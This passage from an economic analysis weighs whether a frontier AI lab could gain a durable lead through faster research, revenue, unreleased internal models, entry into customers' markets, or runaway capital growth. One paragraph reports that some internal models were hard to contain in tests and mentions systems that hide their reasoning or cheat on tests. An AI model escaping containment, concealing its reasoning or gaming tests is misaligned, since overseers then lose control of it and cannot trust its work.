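Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research by much less. If coding takes up a share s of the time a project needs, and it becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

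1 / (1 − s + s/8)

The project would go about 1.4 times as fast if coding is 30% of the work and 1.8 times as fast if it is half. Coding would have to be 57% of the work for the project to take half as long. Writing code faster doesn't reduce the computing time that training runs and experiments need.

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, though the company was less confident of this than before. It had previously relied partly on staff surveys, which METR (2026) criticised because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended larger surveys and other kinds of evidence.

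A research speed-up helps the leader pull ahead only if rivals do not get the same one. If a private model makes a company's research 10% faster than its rivals', the company gains about five weeks of progress on them each year. In the logit model of demand, a five-week lead increases sales by about a third at equal prices, which is useful but far from decisive. A company whose research was three times as fast as its rivals' would gain two years of progress on them each year.

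### Whether profits buy a larger lead

Revenue from a good model can fund the development of the next one. Anthropic wanted to reach $30 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 and got there eight months early, according to Axios. OpenAI's finance chief had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if its revenue didn't grow faster.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market could become more concentrated because a company with more customers can spread the fixed cost of training over more sales. One model can also serve many industries, so success in one helps pay for entry into others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that established technology companies can use their control of computing, data, models and distribution to hold back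 competitors.

But Zhang and colleagues estimate that $75 to $86 of every $100 a developer invests in model versions only replaces value that older versions have lost. The capability that the developer carries into later models lasts longer, but still loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value each year. A leader that earns twice as much as its rival can therefore stay ahead, but only by continuing to spend.

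Competition also passes many of the gains to customers. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A company with the only model that can do a valuable job can charge a high price until a rival catches up, so the time rivals take to copy the model limits the company's profits as well as its technical lead.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

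Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills reports that an unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to release future models, and some people wanted to keep the strongest ones inside the companies.

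These accounts don't measure the size of the private lead, and an earlier case suggests that it can vary with the measure used. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent work and creating data. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the model was only 1.5 points ahead on one capability index, or about a month of progress, but had improved much more on a test of whether it could replace Anthropic's researchers. Such a model could be worth more to its owner than its score on a general index would indicate.

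Market share doesn't show how much computing capacity a company uses for research, because it counts only what the company sells. Suppose the only two companies in a market have equally good models and 100 units of computing capacity each. One sells 90 units and uses 10 for research, while the other sells 40 and uses 60. The first has 69% of the market, but the second spends six times as much computing on its next model. If that research succeeds, the second company may soon have a much better model.

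If a company kept a model for its own use, its rivals could not distil it. If the company used the model to trade shares or design medicines, the benefits would appear in trading profits or patents, not in token counts. Measuring the advantage would require records of how the company divides its computing between customers and its own work, and of how much faster it finishes the same research with the private model than with its public one.

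But keeping a model private has drawbacks. The second company gives up more than half the sales its rival makes, and investors may not fund this indefinitely. It must also be able to control the model. Mills reports that the strongest internal models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A system that hides its reasoning or cheats on tests may produce research that its owner can't rely on.

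### Entry into customers' markets

A company can also use its best model to compete with its own customers. Mills describes a proposal for laboratories to keep frontier models to themselves and sell outsiders products based on them, for example in business software, science or mathematics. Some customers already worry about this competition. The Information reported that employees of Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, were concerned about Anthropic's "invasion" of Slack. In coding, the laboratories' own agents already earn more than all other products combined.

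Whether a laboratory profits from competing with its own customers depends on what it already earns from them. Suppose a coding company charges each subscriber $100 a month, pays a laboratory $60 of that for tokens and spends $30 on everything else. The tokens cost the laboratory $20 to produce, so it earns $40 and the coding company earns $10. The laboratory could launch its own product at $70, with the same $30 in other costs, and the coding company would lose money if it matched that price. But the laboratory would then earn only $20 from each subscriber who switched, half what it earned by selling tokens.

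The laboratory has more reason to enter the coding company's market if that company could switch to another model. If it switched, a laboratory without its own coding product might lose the whole $40. Cursor, for example, built its Composer models on open weights while still selling access to the laboratories' models. A laboratory's decision to enter a customer's market may therefore show that it doesn't expect its lead in models to keep that customer. The laboratory could also have a better product, or want the data that comes from serving users directly.

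A laboratory entering a new industry needs more than a better model. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that most organisations gain much less from replacing a six-month-old model with the latest one than from reorganising work, obtaining private data and overcoming internal resistance. These obstacles protect established companies from new competitors, but may protect them less from a laboratory that buys an established company or starts a new one with no old ways of working to change.

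### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Forethought considers an extreme case in which one company gains a monopoly on frontier AI and uses it to build more physical capital than everyone else has. The company starts with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company has nine months before a rival catches up. If its equipment can build a copy of itself every month, the total value of that equipment doubles nine times, to $512 trillion.

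Forethought estimates much slower growth for the period just after AI can do all human work, with physical capital doubling about once a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would become only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world did not grow. The company would have to keep its monopoly throughout, and governments would have strong reasons to stop it, since factories on that scale could also produce weapons.

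Forethought originally called this outcome plausible but unlikely. It later judged it more plausible, because the AI might already have greatly improved its own software and be able to design machines that reproduce much faster. The machines would still need materials, energy and places to build, most of which others would own at the start.
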